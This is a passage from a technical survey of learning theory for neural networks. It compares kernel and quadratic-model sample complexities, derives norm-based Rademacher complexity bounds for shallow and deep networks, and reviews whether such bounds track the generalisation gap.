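For the single polynomial, the sample size for the linear part comes from the label-dependent bound of Arora and colleagues. The sample size for the quadratic part is $p/d$ times as large, or 0.004 times for $p=4$ and $d=1{,}000$. Both can still be enormous. On evenly spread inputs of norm 1, outputs of order 1 require $\alpha^2\|\beta\|^{2p}$ of order $d^p$, so the quadratic part needs order $d^{p-1}$ examples and the linear part order $d^p$.

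Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one method is better, and Bai and Lee say that no general lower bound for the NTK was known. However, *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (Nichani, Bai and Lee, 2022) cites a lower bound of order $d^p$ for learning a degree-$p$ polynomial with any rotation-invariant kernel when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The infinite-width NTK is such a kernel, so the advantage of a factor of about $d$ is real in that setting.

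Noisy 2-XOR allows a comparison with a lower bound proved for that specific problem. The label is the product $x_1x_2$ of two random signs, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs that have nothing to do with it. These coordinates are the noise, since the labels themselves are always correct. The product is a quadratic function with two nonzero eigenvalues,

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big],$$

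so $B$ is of order 1. With $C^2=d$ and $M^2$ of order $1/d$, the network needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove the lower bound in *Regularization Matters*. With up to order $d^2$ examples, every function the NTK can build from the training inputs has a classification error above some positive constant, with probability at least $1-d^{-5}$. They explain that the kernel averages over infinitely many random features and cannot concentrate on the few informative ones without a very large norm. Functions built from a limited sample must therefore fit the labels mostly through the noise coordinates. At $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the quadratic part needs a thousand examples and the NTK needs a million.

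Wei and colleagues study the NTK of a ReLU network in which both layers train, while Bai and Lee's randomised network uses the cubed ReLU and trains only the hidden layer. The separation is therefore between Bai and Lee's network and the kernel of a different network. Wei and colleagues also use a rotated version of XOR, with $(\pm1,0)$ labelled $+1$ and $(0,\pm1)$ labelled $-1$, which slightly changes the scale of the two informative coordinates.

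A network can beat the kernel on this problem without random signs. Wei and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with at least four hidden units and very weak weight decay has a test error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at the global minimum of its penalised loss. Four units are enough because $\max(0,\pm x_1)$ and $\max(0,\pm x_2)$ separate the classes. For infinitely wide networks, they also prove that a form of noisy gradient descent reaches the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps.

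In the third example, $A$ is an unknown symmetric matrix of rank $r$ with eigenvalues between $-1$ and $1$, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Each training example gives one number, $x^\top Ax$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $r=5$, the table lists sample sizes of 25,000 and 25 million, before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$.

This overstates the difference, because the figure for the linear part uses the nuclear norm of $A$ when the Frobenius norm, which is at most $\sqrt r$, is enough. The sharper upper bound is $d^2r/\varepsilon^2$, or 5 million. The ratio between the two methods is then $r/d$ instead of $1/d$, and the advantage disappears as $r$ approaches $d$, as it did for the nuclear-norm limit on quadratic functions.

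The nuclear norm also determines the best value of $B$. Bai and Lee give each eigenvector of $A$ an equal share of the hidden units, which makes $B^4$ of order $r\|A\|_F^2$. Making the shares proportional to the absolute eigenvalues would reduce $B^4$ to order $\|A\|_{\rm nuc}^2$.

### Higher-order parts

Random signs remove the first-order term. To remove every term below order $k$, Bai and Lee pair up units with the same starting weights and opposite output weights. They multiply a common weight change $u_j$ by a random number $z_+$ in one unit of the pair and $z_-$ in the other. The term of order $q$ is then proportional to $z_+^q-z_-^q$. Its average is zero for all $q<k$ if the first $k-1$ moments of $z_+$ and $z_-$ are equal, and nonzero at order $k$ if the $k$-th moments differ by 1.

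For $k=3$, let $z_+$ be 1.26 with probability $1/3$ and $-0.63$ with probability $2/3$, and let $z_-$ have the distribution of $-z_+$. Both have mean 0 and the same variance, but their third moments are $1/2$ and $-1/2$. Each unit now moves by about $m^{-1/(2k)}$, and the unwanted terms are of the same order. Reducing them to 0.01 requires a width of about $10^8$ for $k=2$ and $10^{12}$ for $k=3$.

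The complexity bound follows the same steps, with the products of $k$ input coordinates in place of $xx^\top$. For $k\ge3$ and inputs uniform on a sphere of radius $C$, the gap is at most of order

$$C^kB^k\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n\,d^{k-1}}}+\frac1n\right)+\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ limits $\big(\sum_j\|u_j\|^{2k}\big)^{1/(2k)}$. A bound that holds for any inputs has $1/\sqrt n$ in place of the bracket. If the first term in the bracket dominates, the required sample size falls by a factor of $d^{k-1}$ compared with the linear part.

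The term $1/n$ can prevent the full saving. It arises because a weight vector can point along one training input $x_i$, where the $k$-th power of their inner product is as large as possible. For a cubic target $(\beta^\top x)^3$ with outputs of order 1, the linear part needs order $d^3$ examples. The full saving of $d^2$ would reduce this to order $d$, but the term $1/n$ raises it to $d^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 instead of 100 at $d=100$. For targets of this form with degree $p$, the full saving is available only if $p\ge2k-2$.

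Bai and Lee do not prove that training succeeds for $k\ge3$. To isolate the order-$k$ term, they assume that the activation equals its Taylor series. For the complexity bound, they assume that the activation's $k$-th derivative is proportional to ReLU, but no function satisfies both conditions.

### The price of the guarantee

Several of these assumptions exclude standard networks. The second derivative of the activation must be Lipschitz, which rules out ReLU. The output weights stay fixed, so the bound does not cover the terms that appear when both layers are trained. The guarantee also applies to a loss averaged over random signs, and Bai and Lee leave proving that a fixed set of weights can do as well to future work.

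The required width is also very large. Bai and Lee give order $n^4$ as an example of a sufficient width for the generalisation bound, which is $10^{16}$ hidden units when $n=10{,}000$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $C=B=1$, the term $d^2C^2B^2/\sqrt m$ is then 0.01, the same as $1/\sqrt n$.

One condition of the training guarantee is an even larger width, of order $d^2(CB)^{20}/\varepsilon^4$. In the XOR and low-rank examples, $C$ is $\sqrt d$ and $B$ does not depend on $d$, so the required width is of order $d^{12}/\varepsilon^4$. At $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^{40}$, ignoring constants.

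### Using both parts at once

Removing the linear part gives up its main strength, the ability to learn any polynomial of degree $k$ from order $d^k$ examples, however many directions the polynomial depends on. Nichani and colleagues keep both parts. Their target is an arbitrary polynomial of degree at most $k$ plus a sum of $R$ powers $\alpha_i(\beta_i^\top x)^{k+1}$, for instance a linear function plus a few squares. They train a two-layer network on inputs uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and prove that order $d^k$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in $R$. The linear part alone needs order $d^{k+1}$ examples to learn this target. The bound for the quadratic part alone is order $K^2d^k$, where $K$ is the number of directions in the target and can be much larger than $d$.

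The weights still have to move far enough for the quadratic part to matter, but there are no random signs to keep the linear part small. Nichani and colleagues therefore look at how the gradient features $g(x)$ vary over new inputs, and divide the $md$ directions of weight space into three groups. About $d^k$ directions have large variance and represent the polynomials of degree at most $k$. In a second group, moving the weights by a distance of order 1 already makes the predictions on new inputs too large. The remaining directions have an average variance of only $1/m$.

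In a wide network, almost all directions belong to the last group. A random weight change of length $s$ therefore gives the linear part a mean square of about $s^2/m$. If every unit moves by $m^{-1/4}$, then $s^2=\sqrt m$ and the mean square is $1/\sqrt m$, the same as with random signs.

Training steers the weights into these directions by penalising the mean square of the linear part outside the first group, both on the training inputs and over the input distribution. Together with a limit on the linear part inside the first group, this penalty amounts to confining the weights to an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's axes depend on the starting weights and the inputs but not on the labels. Random signs are used only in the proof, to show that suitable weights exist.

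The complexity bound is the sum of the complexities of the linear and quadratic parts. The linear part, restricted to the first group and with a mean square output of at most order 1, has complexity of order $\sqrt{d^k/n}$. This has the form of a parameter-counting bound with $d^k$ effective directions in place of all $md$ weights. The quadratic part has complexity of order $B^2\sqrt{d/n}$. Representing the $R$ powers requires $B^4$ of order $d^{k-1}$, so the quadratic part's complexity is also of order $\sqrt{d^k/n}$.

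The proof again requires an unrealistic width, at least of order $n^4d^{26(k+1)/3}$. For $k=1$, $d=100$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is more than $10^{46}$, ignoring constants. Using these values of $d$ and $n$ and a width of 10,000, Nichani and colleagues trained the sum of the linear and quadratic parts on a linear function plus one square. The training error came close to zero for every strength of the penalty on the training inputs. The test error stayed near 0.6 with little or no penalty, because the linear part overfitted the square, and fell to about 0.2 with a strong penalty. The experiment omitted the penalty over the input distribution, which the proof requires.

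Standard networks can apparently learn such targets without any special penalty. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer networks by ordinary gradient descent on a general quadratic function plus a few cubes. The number of samples needed to bring the test loss below 0.1 grew roughly like $d^2$, whereas a kernel method needs order $d^3$. This agrees with the theory for the two parts together but does not prove that the quadratic part is responsible, since full networks also contain higher-order terms.

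Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, extend the approach to deeper networks. They pass the inputs through a fixed random layer, then study the linear and quadratic parts of a wide two-layer network on top of it. These models are part of the Taylor expansion of a three-layer network.

Quadratic models also reproduce an effect of large learning rates that linear models cannot. In the linear part, the squared error grows without limit if the step size exceeds $2/\lambda_i$ for an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the kernel matrix. In real networks, the loss can instead rise and then fall, a pattern known as the catapult phase. A quadratic model can recover in the same way because its gradients change during training, so the large eigenvalue can shrink until the steps are stable again. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks*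 (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that quadratic models have this phase, and finds in experiments that they generalise similarly to neural networks, especially at these large learning rates.

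## Bounds for whole two-layer networks and their size on trained models

Bounding the Rademacher complexity of the network itself, without a Taylor expansion, avoids the extreme widths that the proofs for the linear and quadratic parts require. The bounds below also allow both layers to train, and most of them cover ReLU. We write the network as

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\varphi(w_j^\top x),$$

where the output weights $v_j$ now include the factor $1/\sqrt m$. The activation $\varphi$ is 1-Lipschitz with $\varphi(0)=0$, and $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$.

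### Peeling off one layer at a time

Peeling removes the layers one by one, starting at the output, until only linear functions remain. For fixed random signs $\sigma_i$, let $s(w)=\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(w^\top x_i)$ be the correlation of a single hidden unit with these signs. The correlation of the whole network is then $\sum_jv_js(w_j)$.

Suppose that $\|v\|\le B_v$ and that every hidden unit satisfies $\|w_j\|\le B_w$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality removes the output layer:

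$$\sum_jv_js(w_j)\ \le\ B_v\Big(\sum_js(w_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}\ \le\ B_v\sqrt m\,\sup_{\|w\|\le B_w}|s(w)|.$$

Only one hidden unit is left. Dropping the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, because $w=0$ gives $s(w)=0$ and so the supremum is never negative. The contraction rule then removes the activation. What remains is the class of linear functions with norm at most $B_w$, so for inputs of norm at most $C$

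$$R_S\le2B_vB_wC\sqrt{\frac mn}.$$

Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *CS229M/STATS214*, call this bound undesirable because it grows with the width, while in experiments wider networks generalise better.

The factor $\sqrt m$ comes from allowing every unit the full norm $B_w$, not from loose inequalities. If all units have the same weights $w$ and $v_j=B_v/\sqrt m$, the network computes $\sqrt m\,B_v\varphi(w^\top x)$. For ReLU, the identity $t=\varphi(t)-\varphi(-t)$ shows that single units have at least half the complexity of linear functions, so the complexity of the class grows like $\sqrt m$.

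A limit on the path norm, $\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$, makes the units share one budget. ReLU satisfies $\varphi(ct)=c\,\varphi(t)$ for $c>0$, so we can take the length of each weight vector outside the activation:

$$\sum_jv_j\|w_j\|\,s\Big(\frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}\Big)\ \le\ \Big(\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|\Big)\sup_{\|w\|\le1}|s(w)|.$$

The other steps are the same as before. If the path norm is at most $B$, the complexity is at most $2BC/\sqrt n$ at every width.

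Weight decay on both layers limits the path norm, much as it limits the nuclear norm for squared activations. Doubling $v_j$ and halving $w_j$ changes neither the function nor the path norm. Since $\frac12(v_j^2+\|w_j\|^2)\ge|v_j|\|w_j\|$, with equality when $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a given function is twice the function's smallest path norm. Ma and colleagues also show that the best margin available at path norm 1 never falls as the width grows. By a result of Wei and colleagues, this margin stops improving at $n+1$ units.

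With ordinary starting weights, however, the factor of $\sqrt m$ returns. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, usually draws hidden weights with variance $2/d$ and output weights with variance $2/m$. Each $\|w_j\|$ is then about 1.4 and each $|v_j|$ averages $1.13/\sqrt m$, so the path norm is about $1.6\sqrt m$ before training. Removing this contribution requires measuring the hidden weights relative to their initial values.

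### A limit for each hidden unit

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) first looked at which norms shrink as networks get wider. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to fit the training data, but test error kept falling well beyond that width, even without weight decay.

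On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually rose with width, while the layer's distance from initialisation fell. The trained weight vectors were almost orthogonal to their initial values in narrow networks and almost aligned with them in wide ones. For the output layer, the norm and the distance from initialisation were nearly equal, so using the distance instead of the norm gains little.

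They therefore limit each unit separately, with $|v_j|\le\alpha_j$ and $\|w_j-w_j^0\|\le\beta_j$. Because no unit's limit depends on another's, the supremum over the network is a sum of suprema over single units. Within a unit, $\varphi(w_j^\top x)$ is the starting feature $\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x)$ plus a change. The change contributes at most $2\beta_j\|X\|_F$, by contraction. The starting feature does not average away, since $v_j$ can take either sign, but its contribution is at most the length of its vector of values on the sample. For one output this gives

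$$R_S\le\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j\left(2\beta_j\|X\|_F+\sqrt{\sum_i\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x_i)^2}\right).$$

Their theorem covers several outputs and has larger constants. They also prove that, for zero starting weights and $d=m\le n$, the complexity on some samples is at least a constant times $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j\|X\|_F/n$. This lower bound holds even when the operator norm of the hidden layer is restricted to at most the largest $\beta_j$. The complexity can therefore exceed the estimate from the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of $\sqrt m$, which does not happen for linear networks.

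The weakness of this approach is that it requires $2m$ limits to be set before training. Covering all their possible values adds a term of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithms, for the same reason that choosing many axis lengths from the data loosened the bound for ellipsoids. With 50,000 examples, this term is 0.14 at 1,024 units and 0.81 at 32,768. A second theorem reduces it to about $1/\sqrt n$ by replacing the Frobenius norms with norms that emphasise the units with the largest weights or movements. This replacement barely increases the distance if all units move equally far, but multiplies it by about $\sqrt m/e$ if only one unit moves.

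On the trained networks, this was the only bound in Neyshabur and colleagues' comparison that fell as the width grew, and above 1,024 units it was smaller than the VC bound. It was still vacuous because it would need far more examples than were available, and they describe the numerical values as very loose. They present the bound as a way to compare networks of different sizes.

### When the reference matrix matters

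For linear functions, the centre of a norm ball has no effect on complexity. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, show that the centre can matter once the weights form a matrix. They study functions $x\mapsto g(Wx)$ with inputs of norm at most 1, where $g$ is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function of all $m$ outputs together and $\|W-W_0\|_F\le B$.

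If $W$ has one row, $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples reduce the complexity to $\varepsilon$ for every $W_0$. With many rows and $W_0=0$, the number of examples needed can be exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 100 examples are enough with one row, while with many rows the exponent can be 100 times an unspecified constant.

The number of examples needed is finite, whatever the dimensions. A matrix of Frobenius norm $B$ has at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values above $\varepsilon$, and dropping the others changes $g(Wx)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. This leaves a Lipschitz function of at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ variables, and learning such functions takes a number of examples exponential in the number of variables.

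Even this guarantee fails when $W_0$ is nonzero, as the following construction shows. Let the inputs be $x_i=(e_0+e_i)/\sqrt2$ for $i=1,\dots,n$, where $e_0,\dots,e_n$ are coordinate unit vectors, and take $\varepsilon\le1/2$. The first rows of $W_0$ map $e_0$ to zero and multiply the other coordinates by $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so that $W_0x_i=2\varepsilon e_i$ identifies the example. The remaining $2^n$ rows are zero, one for each possible labelling of the sample.

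To produce a labelling $y$, we put the single entry $\sqrt2$ into the row that belongs to $y$, in the column for $e_0$. This moves $W$ by a distance of $\sqrt2$ and adds 1 to that row's entry in every $Wx_i$. The output vector then determines both the example and the labelling, so $g$ can return $\varepsilon y_i$. Output vectors on which $g$ must take different values are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $g$ can be 1-Lipschitz. The class can therefore match any signs at scale $\varepsilon$, for every $n$, within a ball of fixed radius.

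The operator norm of $W_0$ is $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt n$ times larger. If $W$ starts from $W_0$, it can already distinguish the examples, whereas it would have to move away from a starting point of zero to do so.

Magen and Shamir then find a variant in which $g$ is convex and $W_0$ has operator norm $4\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. For a convex loss, one pass of stochastic gradient descent over the $n$ examples comes within $B/\sqrt n$ of the best expected loss in the ball, which is 0.01 for $B=\sqrt2$ and $n=20{,}000$. Uniform convergence still fails, because for every $n$ there is a distribution on $2n$ points under which some matrix in the ball has a sample loss that differs from its expected loss by a fixed amount. Learning can therefore succeed even when a bound over a ball of weights is vacuous.

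Standard networks apply the activation to each unit separately, which rules out this construction. For activations whose derivative is $\mu$-Lipschitz, Magen and Shamir bound the complexity by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1+B_vC\big(B_0+(\mu+1)B(1+B_0C)\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from logarithms, where $B_0$ is the operator norm of $W_0$. Neither $m$ nor $d$ appears, even in a logarithm, but the result excludes ReLU. Some dependence on $B_0$ is necessary. With $\varphi(t)=t$ and $B=0$, the functions $v^\top W_0x$ can already include every linear function of norm $B_vB_0$. Under Kaiming initialisation, $B_0$ is about $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{m/d})$, so a very wide network still pays for its width indirectly.

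### The path norm of the change

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, by Yunwen Lei and Yufeng Xie, combines the path norm with distance from initialisation. It limits

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|$$

and allows any Lipschitz activation. The path norm $\kappa$ is never larger than $\|v\|\,\|W-W_0\|_F$. If all output weights are equal and only one hidden unit moves, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

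The earlier trick of taking $\|w_j\|$ outside the activation no longer works, because the relevant length is now $\|w_j-w_j^0\|$. Lei and Xie instead divide $\varphi(w_j^\top x)-\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x)$ by this length. Contraction does not apply directly to the ratio, because the denominator varies and can be close to zero. They therefore treat units that have barely moved separately and sort the others into shells around the starting point, each with twice the outer radius of the last. Within a shell, the denominator varies by at most a factor of 2, so contraction applies again. Taking the maximum over all shells and all $m$ units introduces only a logarithm into the bound. Confusingly, this sorting into shells is also called peeling.

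For one output and a 1-Lipschitz activation, the result is

$$R_S\le\frac{B_v}n\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x_i)^2}+\frac\kappa n\left((2+\sqrt5)\|X\|_F+c_m\Big\|\sum_ix_ix_i^\top\Big\|_{\rm op}^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is now the largest path norm in the class and $c_m$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln m}$. The logarithm multiplies only the operator norm. If the effective rank of the inputs is larger than about $\ln m$, the term with the logarithm is no larger than a constant times the one before it.

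For ReLU networks with $\|v\|\le B_v$ and $\|W-W_0\|_F\le B$, there is also a lower bound:

$$R_S\ge\frac{(B-r_0)B_v}{4\sqrt2\,n}\|X\|_F+\frac{B_v}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x_i)^2},\qquad r_0=\min_j\|w_j^0\|.$$

Lei and Xie obtain the term with $B-r_0$ by cancelling the starting weights of one unit, pointing it in an arbitrary direction and giving it all the output weight. The largest path norm under these limits is $B_vB$, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to the logarithm when $B$ is well above $r_0$. In the abstract, Lei and Xie describe the match as exact up to a constant, but in the conclusion they allow for a logarithmic factor. Under Kaiming initialisation, $r_0$ is usually somewhat below 1.4. For networks that move less than $r_0$, the term is negative and adds nothing.

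Both bounds contain the starting features $\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x_i)$, multiplied by the norm of the output weights. Lei and Xie state that this contribution does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, which is correct if the variance of the hidden weights is proportional to $1/m$. With the usual variance of $2/d$ and inputs of norm 1, the contribution is about $B_v\sqrt{m/(nd)}$, which grows like $\sqrt m$. Only the part of the bound that comes from training then depends logarithmically on width.

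### Values on trained networks

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary image classification problems. One used the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with 13,007 training examples, and the other used airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The inputs had 1,024 coordinates and norm 1. The ReLU networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10, and each experiment used five random seeds.

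Training used stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss and stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The bounds use the ramp loss with margin 1 instead of the logistic loss and include all constants.

On MNIST, the path norm measured from initialisation was much smaller than the one measured from zero, and it hardly changed with width. Of the bounds compared, only the new one stayed below 1 in every setting. The earlier bounds included those based on VC dimension, products of norms and the per-unit limits of Neyshabur and colleagues.

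The next table compares some of these values on the MNIST problem. The parameter-counting column is $\sqrt{p/n}$ without constants or logarithms. The path-norm column is the main term of the bound around zero, $4(\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|+1)/\sqrt n$, for typical Kaiming starting weights with variances $2/d$ and $2/m$.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Parameter counting | Path norm from zero, before training | Lei and Xie's bound after training |
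|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65,600 | 2.2 | 0.48 | below 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,049,600 | 9.0 | 1.8 | below 1 |
| 262,144 | 268,697,600 | 144 | 29 | below 1 |

On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{p/n}$ rises from 2.6 at the smallest width to 116 at the largest. Even the narrowest network has several times as many parameters as training examples.

Lei and Xie call the bound non-vacuous because it keeps the gap below 1, but guessing gives an error of about 0.5 on these problems, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 cannot show that the network has learned anything. A bound on the test error must also include the training loss, which need not be small when training stops at an error of 0.1. Early stopping also helps keep the path norm low, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained until they interpolate the data.

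At the largest width, the constants alone make the bound fairly large. If the hidden weights start with variance $2/d$ and $\|v\|$ stays near 1.4, the initial features contribute about 0.68 to the MNIST bound. Each unit of path norm adds another 0.07 to 0.28, depending on how evenly the inputs are spread.

An earlier paper, *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained bounds below 1 for two-layer networks with PAC-Bayes methods. biggs published its code in *shallow-nets*. Lei and Xie's comparison covers mainly bounds based on norms and parameter counts.

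### The product of norms in deep networks

Peeling extends to any number of layers. Suppose a ReLU network has $L$ layers whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms at most $B_1,\dots,B_L$. To remove a layer, consider the length of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(Wh_i)$, where $h_i$ is the input to that layer. Because ReLU lets us take lengths outside, this vector is longest when all the norm of $W$ sits in one row. A single unit is left, and contraction removes its activation at the cost of a factor of 2. After all the layers, the bound is

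$$R_S\le2^{L-1}\,\frac{C\,B_1B_2\cdots B_L}{\sqrt n}.$$

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, published in 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir replaced the factor $2^{L-1}$ with one that grows only like $\sqrt L$:

$$R_S\le\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\frac{C\,B_1B_2\cdots B_L}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof applies each peeling step to $e^{\lambda Z}$ instead of to $Z$, where $Z$ is the supremum and $\lambda>0$, so the factors of 2 multiply the exponential. Taking the logarithm at the end turns their product $2^L$ into $L\ln2$, which is divided by $\lambda$. The best choice of $\lambda$ then gives a factor that grows as $\sqrt{L}$. For 20 layers, the factor drops from 524,288 to 6.3.

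The product of norms remains, and it usually grows exponentially with depth. A layer of width 1,000 that copies its input unchanged has Frobenius norm 32, so it multiplies the bound by 32 without making the functions any more complicated. A Kaiming-initialised square layer of the same width has norm 45, and ten of them multiply the bound by about $3\cdot10^{16}$, which is too large for any realistic sample size to offset.

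The proof also relies on $\varphi(ct)=c\,\varphi(t)$. Magen and Shamir extend peeling to all Lipschitz activations applied unit by unit, again with limits on the weights measured from zero. Their bound does not depend on width but depends more strongly on depth. Besides the product of Frobenius norms, it contains the operator norms of most layers and a factor $(\ln n)^{3(L-1)/2}$, which is about 1.6 million for five layers and 50,000 examples. Another of their results uses only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the operator norms of the others, with no further dependence on width or depth, but the number of examples it requires is exponential in the square of the product of these norms.

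Researchers still use peeling for deep networks. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the argument of Golowich and colleagues to handle networks of arbitrary width with limited norms. They assume in that part of their analysis that training finds an exact minimum of the training loss. Bounds based on distance from initialisation are less developed for deep networks. Magen and Shamir leave extending their results to deeper networks as an open problem, and so do Lei and Xie.

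### Whether the measures track the gap

A bound that is too large can still be useful if it rises and falls with the actual generalisation gap. Neyshabur and colleagues made this argument for their measure, but their main comparison varied only the width. A measure might follow the gap as the width changes but fail to do so when the learning rate or depth changes.

In 2020, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying the width, depth, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings. For each network they computed over 40 measures, then checked whether the measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some, including one built from the layers' operator norms, tended to be lower for networks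 with larger gaps. Measures of sharpness, which reflect how far one can perturb the weights before the training error rises, did better.

These results were averages over many changes in the training set-up. Later in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a measure that explains generalisation should work under every such change, and that averages can hide failures. They judged each measure by its worst case and found that none did better than a coin flip at predicting whether the gap would grow or shrink.

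*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2024) proves that part of this failure is unavoidable. In the overparameterised setting, a bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function cannot be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions. The norm and margin bounds are of this kind.

A simple version of the argument uses a class that shatters a set of many more than $n$ points. Suppose the points are labelled by independent coin flips and the training sample is drawn from them. One algorithm always returns a fixed function that happens to equal the true labelling. Another fits the sample and labels the remaining points with new coin flips. In both cases, the learned function agrees with the sample and looks random everywhere else, so the sample and function together have the same distribution, as does any bound computed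 from them. The true error is 0 for the first algorithm and close to 1/2 for the second, so on average the bound is off by at least about 1/4 for one of them.

Norm bounds hold in both cases, so they must be loose in the first. They could be tight only under an assumption that rules out such cases, for instance that the true labelling has a small norm.

Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that take the learning algorithm into account, such as stability bounds. They find that if an algorithm learns well on a sufficiently rich collection of distributions, no bound can be close to the algorithm's true error on every distribution. Neither result rules out a bound that is tight for one algorithm on one kind of data.

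## Tests against models whose error is known exactly

For a few simple models, mathematicians can calculate the test error of the trained function, which shows how loose a bound is. The hardest case is a model that fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. Its training error is zero, so the gap between training and test error equals the test error, and a tight bound on the gap cannot be much larger than that.

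### Linear regression that fits noise and still predicts well

Let the labels be $y=w^{*\top}x$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the error be the squared difference between prediction and label. With more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors interpolate the data, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterises when this solution predicts nearly as well as possible. The directions unimportant for prediction must greatly outnumber the training examples.

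Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study a case simple enough to calculate by hand. A few signal coordinates have variance 1 and determine the label up to noise. The other coordinates, which they call junk, are unrelated to the label and have total variance $\lambda$. With enough junk coordinates, the junk parts of the training inputs are nearly orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt\lambda$, so the minimum-norm interpolator can fit each example's noise along that example's junk direction. A new input has almost no component along any of these directions, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. In the limit of infinitely many junk coordinates, the interpolator's predictions on new inputs are those of ridge regression on the signal coordinates alone, with penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$.

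With $n=10{,}000$, 20 signal coordinates, a million junk coordinates, $\lambda=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\|w^*\|=1$, the shortest interpolator has norm about 10 and test error about 1.012. The true weights have error 1, and always predicting zero has error 2. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro also calculate the expected error of the best interpolator anyone could choose knowing $w^*$ and the input distribution, which is $\sigma^2(d-1)/(d-1-n)$, or 1.010 here. With only twice as many coordinates as examples, it would be about 2, so interpolating noise is harmless only when $d$ is much larger than $n$.

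The standard Rademacher bound is far too large in this example. The inputs have norm about 11, so the ball of radius 10 has complexity 1.1. Predictions in this ball can reach 110, so the squared loss has a large Lipschitz constant and contraction gives a bound of about 500.

A sharper argument for the same ball would not help much. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro prove that the largest gap in the ball grows at least like $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$, which tends to infinity if $\lambda/n$ tends to zero. The second-moment matrix of the sample differs from the true one by order $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$ in operator norm. A weight vector in the direction where the two matrices differ most multiplies this difference by its squared length, which can be as large as $\sigma^2n/\lambda$.

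### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

Replacing the ball with a smaller class does not always help. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct a linear classification problem in which uniform convergence fails even for the class that contains only the functions training returns on typical samples, which is the smallest class that could work.

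Each input has a signal part $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and $D$ noise coordinates with total variance 32. One gradient step from zero gives weights $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ on the noise, where $z_i$ is the noise part of example $i$. The table shows how much each part contributes to $y\,w^\top x$ when $D=1000n$. The values in the noise column typically fluctuate by about 1. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

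| Inputs | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New examples | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training examples with $z_i$ reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

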